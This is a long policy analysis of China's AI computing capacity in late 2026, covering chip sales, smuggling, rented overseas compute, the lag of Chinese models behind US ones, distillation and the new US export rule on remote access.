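Beijing's policy is more likely than supply to have been the main obstacle, because Nvidia had said it was going ahead with making H200s for Chinese customers. Chinese regulators had already blocked the H20 after Washington allowed it, and the H200 competes even more directly with Huawei's best chips. The US conditions may also have delayed orders or deterred buyers. It's difficult to tell how much each government contributed, but China wouldn't necessarily import more chips if Washington relaxed its rules further.

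IAPS calculated that sales up to the cap would increase China's processing power by over 250 percent over the country's projected 2026 baseline. That baseline must be quite small, because adding 890,000 H100e to the 4.6 million in IFP's forecast would be an increase of 19 percent, and Huawei's production in 2026 alone is about as large as the cap. The effect on a single developer could still be large. IAPS estimates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as the American company xAI had in its largest data center, Colossus 2, in March 2026.

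Chinese companies have turned instead to Nvidia's gaming and workstation chips. China Money Network reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have been buying the RTX Pro 5000 and the RTX Pro 6000D, so China's ban on the 6000D evidently didn't stop every purchase. They have also reportedly ordered more than two million of the upcoming RTX Pro 5500 for delivery after 2026. Chinese regulators are examining whether companies need them.

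Two million of these cards could noticeably change the forecast. US rules have generally let such cards into China without a license only if they are slightly slower than an A100, so each would be worth at most about 0.3 H100e, and the whole order at most about 600,000 H100e. It isn't clear from the press accounts whether IFP counted workstation chips.

For the forecast to hold, 1.4 million H100e of US-designed chips would have to enter China in 2027. Smuggling at the 2025 pace would supply about 500,000, and H200 sales at the 2026 pace another 40,000. Adding every RTX Pro 5500 on order brings the total to 1.1 million. H200 sales up to the full cap would close the gap, but nothing in the first year of licensing makes that likely. Smuggling could also grow, although the US tightened enforcement in November. The US-designed part of China's domestic stock is therefore more likely than the other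 part to fall short of the forecast.

### Which of these chips can train a large model?

Many of Huawei's chips are poorly suited to training. The 950PR, which makes up half of its 2026 production, is designed for the stage of inference when a model reads the user's prompt and slow memory matters less. The chips with HBM are better, but Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

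Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects as many as 8,192 chips, equivalent on paper to about 4,100 H100e. At 40 percent utilization, it could train the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier in about three weeks, or six weeks at 20 percent. But distant chips have to share narrower connections, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge the system's performance. Training on Ascends should become easier as Chinese developers find and fix problems, and Huawei intends the 960DT for training.

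Smuggled H100s and B200s are as fast as the ones American companies use, but getting enough of them into one place is difficult. A developer buying from sellers who have a few hundred chips each would end up with a mixture of servers and perhaps several small clusters. But the largest alleged diversions involved tens of thousands of chips, enough for a large training run if one operator kept them together. A developer may not need to buy the chips, either. Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from another company, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

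H200s bought under license have neither problem. If all 40,000 delivered were in one well-connected data center and ran at 40 percent utilization, they could train a model that needs 17 times the compute of the same example model in about five weeks. But they are probably split among several companies.

The workstation cards are the least useful for training because they lack the fast direct links that Nvidia builds into its data center chips. They can run finished models, adapt small ones and handle minor experiments, which frees better chips for training. So even if all two million RTX Pro 5500s arrive in 2027, they would increase China's H100e count far more than the size of the models it can train.

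## How does China's compute compare with that of the United States, and how much does it matter?

Estimates of the US lead over China in AI compute run from about 6 to 1 to about 16 to 1, mostly because analysts count different things. IFP's reports of October and December 2026 contain five different ratios:

| US lead | What IFP compares | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | Compute for training | October |
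| 11 to 1 | Installed compute | December |
| 10 to 1 (80% range 6–18) | The five largest AI developers in each country | December |
| 8.1 to 1 | Accessible compute | December |
| 6.2 to 1 | The same developers, by memory bandwidth | December |

Other writers usually give a single ratio of US to Chinese national compute. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* gives roughly 10 to 1, based on each country's stock of AI chips, weighted by quality. Avi Parrack's article for the research organization Forethought, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), gives about 9 to 1. Dan Wang gives roughly 7 to 1 in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026) and thinks the gap is still widening. An older comparison, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), put the US share of capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, or 6.4 to 1. All of these ratios are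 close enough to IFP's 8.1 and 11 that differences in date and definition could explain the discrepancies.

IFP's ratio falls from 11 to 8.1 when it switches from installed to accessible compute, because accessible compute includes the 670,000 B300e that IFP thinks Chinese companies use abroad. This drop can be roughly reproduced from IFP's other numbers. According to its October figures, China will have about 3.6 million H100e inside the country at the end of 2026, or 1.4 million B300e. At 11 to 1, the United States would have about 15.8 million B300e. Adding the 670,000 raises China's total by almost half, to 2.1 million, and cuts the ratio to 7.5. IFP's ratio is slightly higher, probably because American companies use chips in other countries too. Those chips would have to add about 8 percent to the US total to explain the difference.

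The ratio by memory bandwidth is lower because China has many chips with fast memory and slow arithmetic. An H20 does about a sixteenth as much arithmetic as a B300 but reads its memory half as fast. Since memory often limits how quickly a chip can generate an answer, the bandwidth ratio of 6.2 to 1 may better indicate how many users each side's developers can serve.

The press accounts don't explain how IFP reached 16 to 1 for training. If all of the American compute were suitable for large training runs but only half of China's accessible compute were, the 8.1 to 1 ratio would become about 16 to 1. That seems plausible, because much of China's stock consists of H20s, Huawei's inference chips and servers smuggled in small batches. But IFP may instead have compared how much compute each country's developers devote to training.

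### Compute by developer

IFP's December report also estimates the compute of individual developers:

| Developer | B300e | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.8 million | 4.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.8 million | 4.5 million |
| ByteDance's Seed team | 350,000 | 875,000 |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 88,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each have about as much compute as IFP's October report forecast for all of China at the end of 2026. Together they have 9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 8.8 million the report forecast for China at the end of 2027. These estimates are rough. The 80 percent range for the ratio of compute between the top five US and top five Chinese developers runs from 40 percent below the central figure to 80 percent above it.

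Seed, which develops ByteDance's AI models, ranks first in China because of the chips ByteDance rents abroad. Seed's 875,000 H100e is about as much compute as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026 can provide, and Huawei has many other customers. Abroad, ByteDance can get tens of thousands of Nvidia chips in a single lease. It has the cash and foreign subsidiaries to sign such leases, and enough overseas users to justify them. The ByteDance leases in Malaysia and Norway with published chip counts supply only about 38,000 B300e, so much of the rest probably comes from clusters whose size isn't public, such as Oracle's in Johor.

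Money limits Chinese developers too. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone had about $80 billion in AI capital spending in 2025. Startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have far less money than Alibaba.

### A large data center inside China

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. In a November 2026 study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye estimated that the campus had 81,000 H100e in operation, about 7 percent of the compute in Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

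Cottier and Bye began with satellite images. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers can draw. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the north zone have too little cooling for dense AI servers. Excluding them left four buildings with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Vapor above a cooling tower and the blurred colors of spinning fans suggested that computers were running inside, and Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were operating.

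They then estimated which chips were probably inside, using Huawei's sales over time and assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 90 percent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, because outsiders can't see what is in the racks. If Huawei hasn't filled the buildings, the true number is lower. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute.

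Horinger also uses a lot of electricity for the compute it provides. If the three operating buildings account for three-quarters of the 286 megawatts, the campus gets about 380 H100e from each megawatt, compared with about 1,300 for a rack of B300s. China can build enough power plants to make up for inefficient chips, but that doesn't help if it can't make enough of the chips.

Cottier and Bye searched for other large sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. ByteDance planned to rent a cluster from Aolani in Malaysia that would supply about 90,000 H100e, so a single lease abroad can provide more compute than one of the largest AI data centers in China.

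### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models lag American ones by about 6.5 months, according to IFP's October report, as cited by ServerNews. That is a shorter lag than the large gap in compute might suggest.

To measure a lag like this, analysts combine the results of many tests into one score for each model, and then check when an American model first reached the score that the best Chinese model has now. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, treats models as students and test questions as exam questions. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

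p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50 percent. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results.

CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The tests DeepSeek chose for its own report put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI picked its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, so developers couldn't have trained for them. On one of the non-public tests, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. However, CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the answer.

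| Estimate | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, October | Leading Chinese and US models | 6.5 |
| Epoch AI | Leading models since 2023 | 7 on average (4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, own choice of tests | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4, own choice of tests | 2 |

Epoch AI uses a similar statistical method for its Capabilities Index. It also reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have lagged closed ones by four months since January 2026. This lag is easy to confuse with China's because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

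How far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails the US frontier depends heavily on the index used. When K3 came out in July 2026, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the popular index from the company Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, according to the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* More than half of the Artificial Analysis index comes from agent tasks and short programming problems, which K3 is very good at.

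K3 is much weaker at hacking than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American testing institutes, had models write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

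All of these estimates are backward-looking. Forecasts of how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model usually give a longer gap. In July, scaling01 extended the trends on Epoch AI's index to estimate when they would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April. Moonshot and its Beijing rival Z.ai would each need close to nine months from that launch, and the overall trend for Chinese models gave 11 months. These forecasts are less certain than the backward-looking estimates because they assume that each trend continues.

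Release dates can also distort the lag. American companies sometimes hold back finished models for safety testing or legal reasons, and scaling01 thinks longer testing alone could add a month to the true gap. Comparing scores directly can mislead even more, because when the leading models already answer most questions correctly, a difference of a few percent can represent many months of progress. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), for example, reports a 2.7 percent gap between the two countries' best models, citing Stanford's AI Index.

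### Why is the lag so short?

Part of the answer is that compute grows very quickly. Suppose that a developer's compute quadruples every year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. The developer's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and it takes

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(12)

to catch up with where the leader is today. The growth rates are only illustrative, but they turn a large ratio into a fairly short time:

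| Compute ratio | Example | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | Parrack's estimate for leading labs | 6 |
| 5.1 to 1 | OpenAI and Seed | 8 |
| 8.1 to 1 | Accessible compute | 10 |
| 16 to 1 | Training compute | 13 |
| 51 to 1 | OpenAI and DeepSeek | 19 |

The compute ratios between the leading labs imply about the lag that analysts observe, which makes sense because the best Chinese model comes from one developer, not the whole country. But DeepSeek was only about eight months behind in CAISI's tests, far less than its compute would suggest, so something other than compute must be helping it.

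Developers also use only a small part of their compute for the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Ten thousand H100s could do that in about 12 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released four months earlier, is over a hundred times higher, yet Grok 4 scores only slightly better on Epoch AI's index, 147 to 145. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, K2 Thinking scored about the same with far less training compute.

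#### Distillation

IFP considers distillation one of the main reasons for China's success. To distill another company's model, usually a stronger one, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer can also have the other model grade its model's work. Either way, the developer avoids much of the compute that the other company used to learn how to get good answers.

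Distillation is common and often legitimate. Companies use it to make small versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction of capabilities through unauthorized access to American systems on behalf of a foreign adversary. Most of the dispute between the American and Chinese governments is about this kind.

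In a post on July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's top model on a large scale. China had already rejected American claims that its developers distill "aggressively and maliciously". On July 23, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian credited the country's progress to self-reliance and openness and objected to politicizing technology. In the reply that Caijing printed, Lin did not address whether Moonshot had distilled the model.

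There is good evidence that Chinese developers use distillation. In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026), the documents show that the practice has spread from academic research to commercial development. Chinese companies are writing software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

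It's much harder to say how many months distillation saves. Anthropic released Fable 5, its top public model at the time, only 37 days before Moonshot released K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but the rest of K3's ability must have come from earlier work, which may have included distilling older models. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since the fall of 2025, and scaling01 considers distillation a possible cause. But the Chinese developers may also have concentrated on the kinds of tasks in the index, or had more room to improve.

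The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's poor results in hacking. American companies' public models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so they would provide few examples to copy. If this is right, distillation helps a developer catch up mainly in the capabilities that American companies let the public use.

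#### Efficient methods and following the leader

Chinese developers have also found ways to do more with each chip. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, so it needs less than a tenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of that size. Other methods save work on long texts by having the model look back at only the most relevant parts. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But K3 still reasons less efficiently than American models, according to scaling01.

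These methods can't close the gap by themselves, because American developers can use them too. Chinese developers often publish their methods and release their models' parameters, and a lab with five times as much compute gets the same percentage saving from an efficient technique. Published research does help whoever is behind, because a small lab can skip experiments that others have already run. China is also a major source of such research, with 41 percent of top papers according to Caixin Global.

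Even without published details, it's easier to match a result than to reach it first. The leading developer has to try many ideas, most of which fail, without knowing whether any will work. A follower knows from the leader's product that the goal is possible and roughly what a solution looks like. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Followers can stay close behind this way for years without ever taking the lead. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

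### Will compute matter more in the future?

Compute has uses besides training the best model. RAND argues that America's advantage in compute lets it deploy AI widely, try more approaches and support several leading companies at once. Chinese developers could be only six months behind in quality and still be unable to serve nearly as many customers as American developers.

Parrack thinks compute will matter even more as AI takes over AI research, because a lab with more compute will be able to run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Parrack argues that the United States could afford to slow its AI research for safety reasons, because its real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not a lead of a few months in research. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9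 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the compute ratio because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. The 1.9 figure is roughly the square root of 3.5, but it's a guess because nobody has measured the relationship between compute and research speed well.

The other half of the argument is about using AI. If American and Chinese models were equally good, nine times as much compute would let the United States run nine times as many AI workers in companies and the military. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left to run AI workers (8.5 units to China's 0.5). Both figures assume that arithmetic speed alone limits how many AI workers a country can run. Measured by memory bandwidth, IFP's ratio for the largest developers is only 6.2 to 1, so the advantage could be about a third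 smaller than Parrack's nine to one.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. This is a serious concern on IFP's figures, since all of China's accessible compute would be about equal to OpenAI's or slightly more. But Chinese companies need much of it to serve their customers, and a single project would have to combine different kinds of chips in many countries.

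Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. Chip production is growing so fast that a lead in compute could shrink quickly. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 4.6 million H100e, enough to double China's total in one year.

Parrack's third concern is that the United States might accidentally slow down so much that it loses its lead. Estimates of that lead range from under two months to more than eight, so American officials could easily misjudge how much time they have. Parrack also warns that the lead in research is worth little if rivals can distill American models or steal their parameters. He suggests using the time gained by slowing down to improve security.

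Several forecasters expect the lag to grow. CNAS (2025) predicted in July 2025 that the gap in capabilities should widen if technical trends continued and chip controls increasingly held China back. There is little sign of this so far, as IFP's figure of 6.5 months is close to the average since 2023. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States keeps its lead after tightening export controls and disrupting distillation, and another in which it does neither and Chinese companies catch up.

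The trends scaling01 calculated in July are inconclusive. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic was improving by about 25 points a year, faster than Z.ai (16) and Moonshot (14), but OpenAI was improving by only 14. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if the trends continued. All of these trends date from when Chinese developers could still rent compute freely abroad. According to 정, Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses its overseas compute.

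## What have the US rules of November 2026 changed?

IFP's forecast of 2.8 million H100e assumed that Chinese companies could keep renting abroad as before. About a month after IFP published it, Nvidia limited how much of its partners' business could come from Chinese customers, and then the US government began to require licenses for large rentals.

In early November, Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners, the companies that buy its chips and rent them out, that at least 51 percent of their revenue had to come from outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes the complaint that this would "definitely hurt business". Small operators with one big Chinese customer had the most to lose. Nscale, for example, got 73 percent of its 2025 revenue from ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary. To keep all of that business under such a quota,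 it would have had to nearly triple its revenue from other customers. Oracle has many Western customers and could probably have met the quota easily. Because the quota limited China's share of revenue rather than the amount, Chinese companies could have kept renting more each year as long as other customers did too.

A few days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned at the board's request, after press reports about his connection with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean operator under investigation over possible smuggling. Other reports, which Rhodium Group summarizes, alleged that the Commerce Department had paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The allegation is unproven, but it embarrassed the department. According to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, the rule on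 renting could help the department answer its critics. Officials had wanted such a rule long before the scandal, which probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23. He opposes tighter controls and argues that they push China to become self-reliant sooner. Policy did not soften with his return, and the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List that day.

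### What the rule requires

BIS released the rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. It contains two separate license requirements that apply to renting, one based on who will use the chips and the other on where the chips are going.

Under the requirement about users, an exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if it knows that the data center will provide a large amount of compute to a Chinese company. The same applies to anyone who moves such chips between or within foreign countries. BIS counts a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the requirement covers ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore. It also applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under US arms embargoes, more than 20 in all. Because the requirement covers "direct or indirect" access, a company can't avoid it by putting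 a reseller between the operator and the customer, as Tencent reportedly did in Japan. Choosing a data center in Norway instead of Malaysia doesn't avoid it either.

The rule also covers data centers that already have their chips. Under the EAR, changing what an item is used for can count as a transfer within a country, even if the item stays where it is. An operator that bought chips for European customers therefore needs a license if it later leases a large cluster to a Chinese company. This approach allowed BIS to restrict large rentals without declaring that computing services are exports. Its 2009 opinion that they are not exports still stands for smaller rentals, though the law firm Wiley Rein writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule "materially narrows" the opinion.

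The other requirement is that anyone sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil must have a license, regardless of who will use the chips. BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there will end up elsewhere, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments, but they still need a license to serve large Chinese customers.

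The table applies both requirements to some examples.

| Transaction after November 19 | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian operator buys 10,000 B300s for European customers | Yes, because of the country |
| Oracle ships 10,000 B300s to its own data center in Malaysia for American customers | No, if the exporter reports it |
| Oracle ships 10,000 B300s to its own data center in Malaysia for Tencent | Yes, because of the customer |
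| A Norwegian operator buys 2,000 B200s for ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary | Yes, because of the customer |
| A Norwegian operator buys 150 B300s for a Chinese startup, its only Chinese customer | No, because the amount is too small |
| A Chinese company rents 10,000 B300s in Virginia | No, because no export takes place |

The control covers roughly the same chips that already needed a license for China, along with servers that contain them and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster says a US chip remains controlled when a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, even if the chip is only a small part of the server's value. The control doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

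The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use advanced factories outside China. This could affect the parts of IFP's forecast that aren't about renting, because China Money Network reported that foreign factories would make about a million Chinese AI chips in 2026.

### About 750 H100s

The license requirement for Chinese customers applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that BIS uses for chips:

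TPP = trillions of operations a second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the same figure, or about 330 B200s.

A GB300 rack with 72 chips is about 180 H100e, so 750 H100e is a little over four racks. The legal limit allows even fewer, because BIS scores a chip by whichever type of arithmetic gives the highest TPP. A B300 scores about 60,000 in 4-bit arithmetic, so three racks would exceed the limit.

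Every deal in the earlier table of known rentals far exceeds the limit. The smallest, ByteDance's cluster in Norway, is more than six times the limit, and Tencent's lease from Oracle is at least 130 times. Training the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would take almost four months on 750 H100s at 40 percent utilization, compared with nine days on 10,000. A startup could still rent enough compute to adapt an existing model or run experiments, but no developer could train a competitive large model on a cluster that small in a reasonable time.

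A developer might try to rent just under 750 H100e in each of many data centers. BIS partly anticipated this by counting data centers as one if they are linked to share work and data as a single system. Unlinked data centers count separately, but they would be of little use for a big training run, though they would work well enough for inference. It would take more than 1,300 of them to provide the 1 million H100e that IFP expected Chinese companies to rent at the end of 2026.

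### The exemption for recommendations

Chinese companies can still rent any amount of compute if they use it only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products to show each user. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) says this exemption comes with reporting requirements. BIS exempted these systems because it considers that they don't pose the same threat to national security as advanced general models.

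Recommender systems use many of the same chips as language models, and operators often can't see what their tenants are running, so a dishonest customer could describe a training cluster as a recommendation cluster. A company like ByteDance could also use the exemption honestly, by moving recommendation work for its foreign users to rented chips and using its own chips for training. The exemption could therefore preserve a noticeable amount of renting, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

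### Existing contracts and the February deadline

Under BIS's text, operators that were already providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027. Some press accounts describe this as 90 days to apply, but an operator could apply in good time and still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to answer.

It's less clear what happens to an operator that misses the deadline. The Korean reporter 정 describes the choice as getting a license or ending the business, but the rule's wording is that such operators will "face future export restrictions". An operator with all the chips it needs might keep its Chinese tenant and accept that it can't buy more. Probably few would risk this, since they will eventually need newer chips and their lenders would object. But the wording makes it more likely that some existing rentals will continue for a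 while.

BIS claims authority for the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it could put it into effect without first asking for public comments. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they focus on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers, either of which BIS could still change.

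### Effects on Southeast Asia

Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the Financial Times reported on November 26. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the halt was a temporary measure while the companies worked out how to comply. US-headquartered buyers can still receive chips in these countries without a license, so a complete halt would go further than the rule requires.

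AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that one executive told a newspaper there was no guidance on how to apply for a license. Banks have put loans for related projects on hold. According to Nanos and colleagues, data center operators that had signed up Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

The day after the rule took effect, the Emirati company DAMAC canceled a $49 million purchase of land in Malaysia, according to 정. DAMAC had reportedly supplied Nvidia compute to Alibaba. The purchase was small next to the billions that a large cluster costs, but it shows why the rule could reduce renting even before BIS refuses any license. Operators have to commit to land, power and hardware long before a cluster opens, which is hard to do without knowing whether they will get the chips or be allowed to serve the tenant.

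A temporary halt could lower the figure for the end of 2027 even if operators later got all the licenses they needed. By the earlier calculation, a six-month delay to every new cluster would lower it to 1.9 million H100e.

### Effects on Chinese developers

Of all the developers, Moonshot probably depends most on renting, because it has few chips of its own and has preferred foreign providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, K4 would come out in January 2027. Sources told Reuters that K4 may now slip to mid-2027 if Moonshot loses its overseas compute, because Chinese data centers can't make up the difference (陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*).

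Moonshot has reportedly rented more compute in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. Renting in Europe only partly avoids the US rules. No European country is on the list of five, so operators there can still buy chips for other customers without a new license. But like Malaysian operators, they need one to provide Moonshot with more than 750 H100e.

Z.ai, another Beijing developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. The model would have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's current products. Z.ai instead released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23. Reuters' sources said the new limits on compute could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

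The rule can't be the main reason that Z.ai missed its original date, since it took effect only on November 19 and existing rentals can run until February. Another reason, according to one source, is that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting better at preventing distillation. Moonshot has reportedly started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, because it has become harder to get training data from OpenAI and Anthropic. (In July, Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation.) The limits on renting compute and on distillation tightened at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any later delay is due to the loss of rented compute.

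These accounts come from anonymous sources, and neither Moonshot nor Z.ai answered Reuters' requests for comment. The predicted delays are plausible, but Moonshot's applies only if the company loses all its overseas compute, which had not happened by early December.

### China's response

On November 17, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, but didn't say what they would be. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, according to EconoTimes. President Trump was about to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, so both governments had a reason to avoid a quick escalation.

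China's warning matters because its retaliation has worked before. When China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, the US suspended its extension of the Entity List for a year. The two governments could make a similar deal over rented compute, and BIS can easily change the terms of the interim rule.

### Three cases for the end of 2027

The rule's effect on China's total compute depends on how much renting continues. The table uses IFP's October figures, in millions of H100e, and assumes that nothing replaces the lost compute and that the 6.0 million inside China doesn't change. It also gives the average rented compute over the year.

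| Rented at the end of 2027 | Average rented over 2027 | China's total | Growth of the total in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.9 | 8.8 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 52% |
| Near zero | About 0.1 | 6.0 | 30% |

In the lowest case, the average is calculated as if renting stops on February 17. China's total would be about a third lower than in the original forecast, but the compute rented over the year would fall by more than 90 percent. Developers that train mainly on rented clusters would therefore lose a much larger share of their compute than China as a whole.

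Chinese companies now look unlikely to reach 2.8 million H100e. They could do so only if BIS granted licenses freely, the government withdrew or suspended the rule, or many operators ignored it. Even then, they would need to add 1.8 million H100e in a year that began with Nvidia's shipments to the main rental markets on hold.

Renting would stay at 1 million only if operators kept most of their existing Chinese tenants, with or without licenses, and new leases just replaced those that ended. That could happen if BIS wanted to avoid breaking long contracts but didn't want the market to grow. If IFP's December estimate of 1.6 million for the end of 2026 is the better starting point, and all of that compute is rented, holding renting at that level would give a total of 7.6 million.

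Renting could fall close to zero if BIS refused most applications and operators complied. Some would remain, because Chinese companies could still use small clusters, recommender systems and data centers in the United States. A hundred separate rentals just below the limit for small clusters would total about 75,000 H100e.

### What could replace the lost compute?

The government could replace unregulated renting with licensed renting. BIS will review applications case by case and could, for example, allow inference but not training. Rhodium Group considers a scenario in which President Trump lets Chinese companies rent from the largest American cloud providers. These providers would have more to lose than a small neocloud if they broke the conditions. The total rented could then approach the original forecast, though the compute would come from different providers.

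The US government could also let more chips into China by approving more H200 sales under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). If China took all 890,000 H200s the cap allows, they would replace about a third of the 2.8 million H100e. But only about 40,000 had arrived by November, largely because of Beijing's policy. Chinese officials might approve more purchases if Chinese companies could no longer rent clusters of better Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia.

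Chinese companies could instead put Chinese chips in data centers abroad, as Alibaba appears to be planning in Johor. These chips need no US license to reach a Malaysian operator if they contain no controlled American technology, and they could serve foreign customers from nearby. But they wouldn't add to China's total compute, because memory shortages limit how many Ascend chips Huawei can make, and sending some to Johor would leave fewer for data centers in China.

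Smuggling could make up some of the loss, and it already pays well. Downing reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s in early November, before the rule came out. But smugglers brought in an estimated 480,000 H100e during 2025, and they would need to bring in almost four times as much to replace the 1.8 million that IFP expected Chinese companies to add by renting. The US is also tightening control of the Southeast Asian routes that smugglers use.

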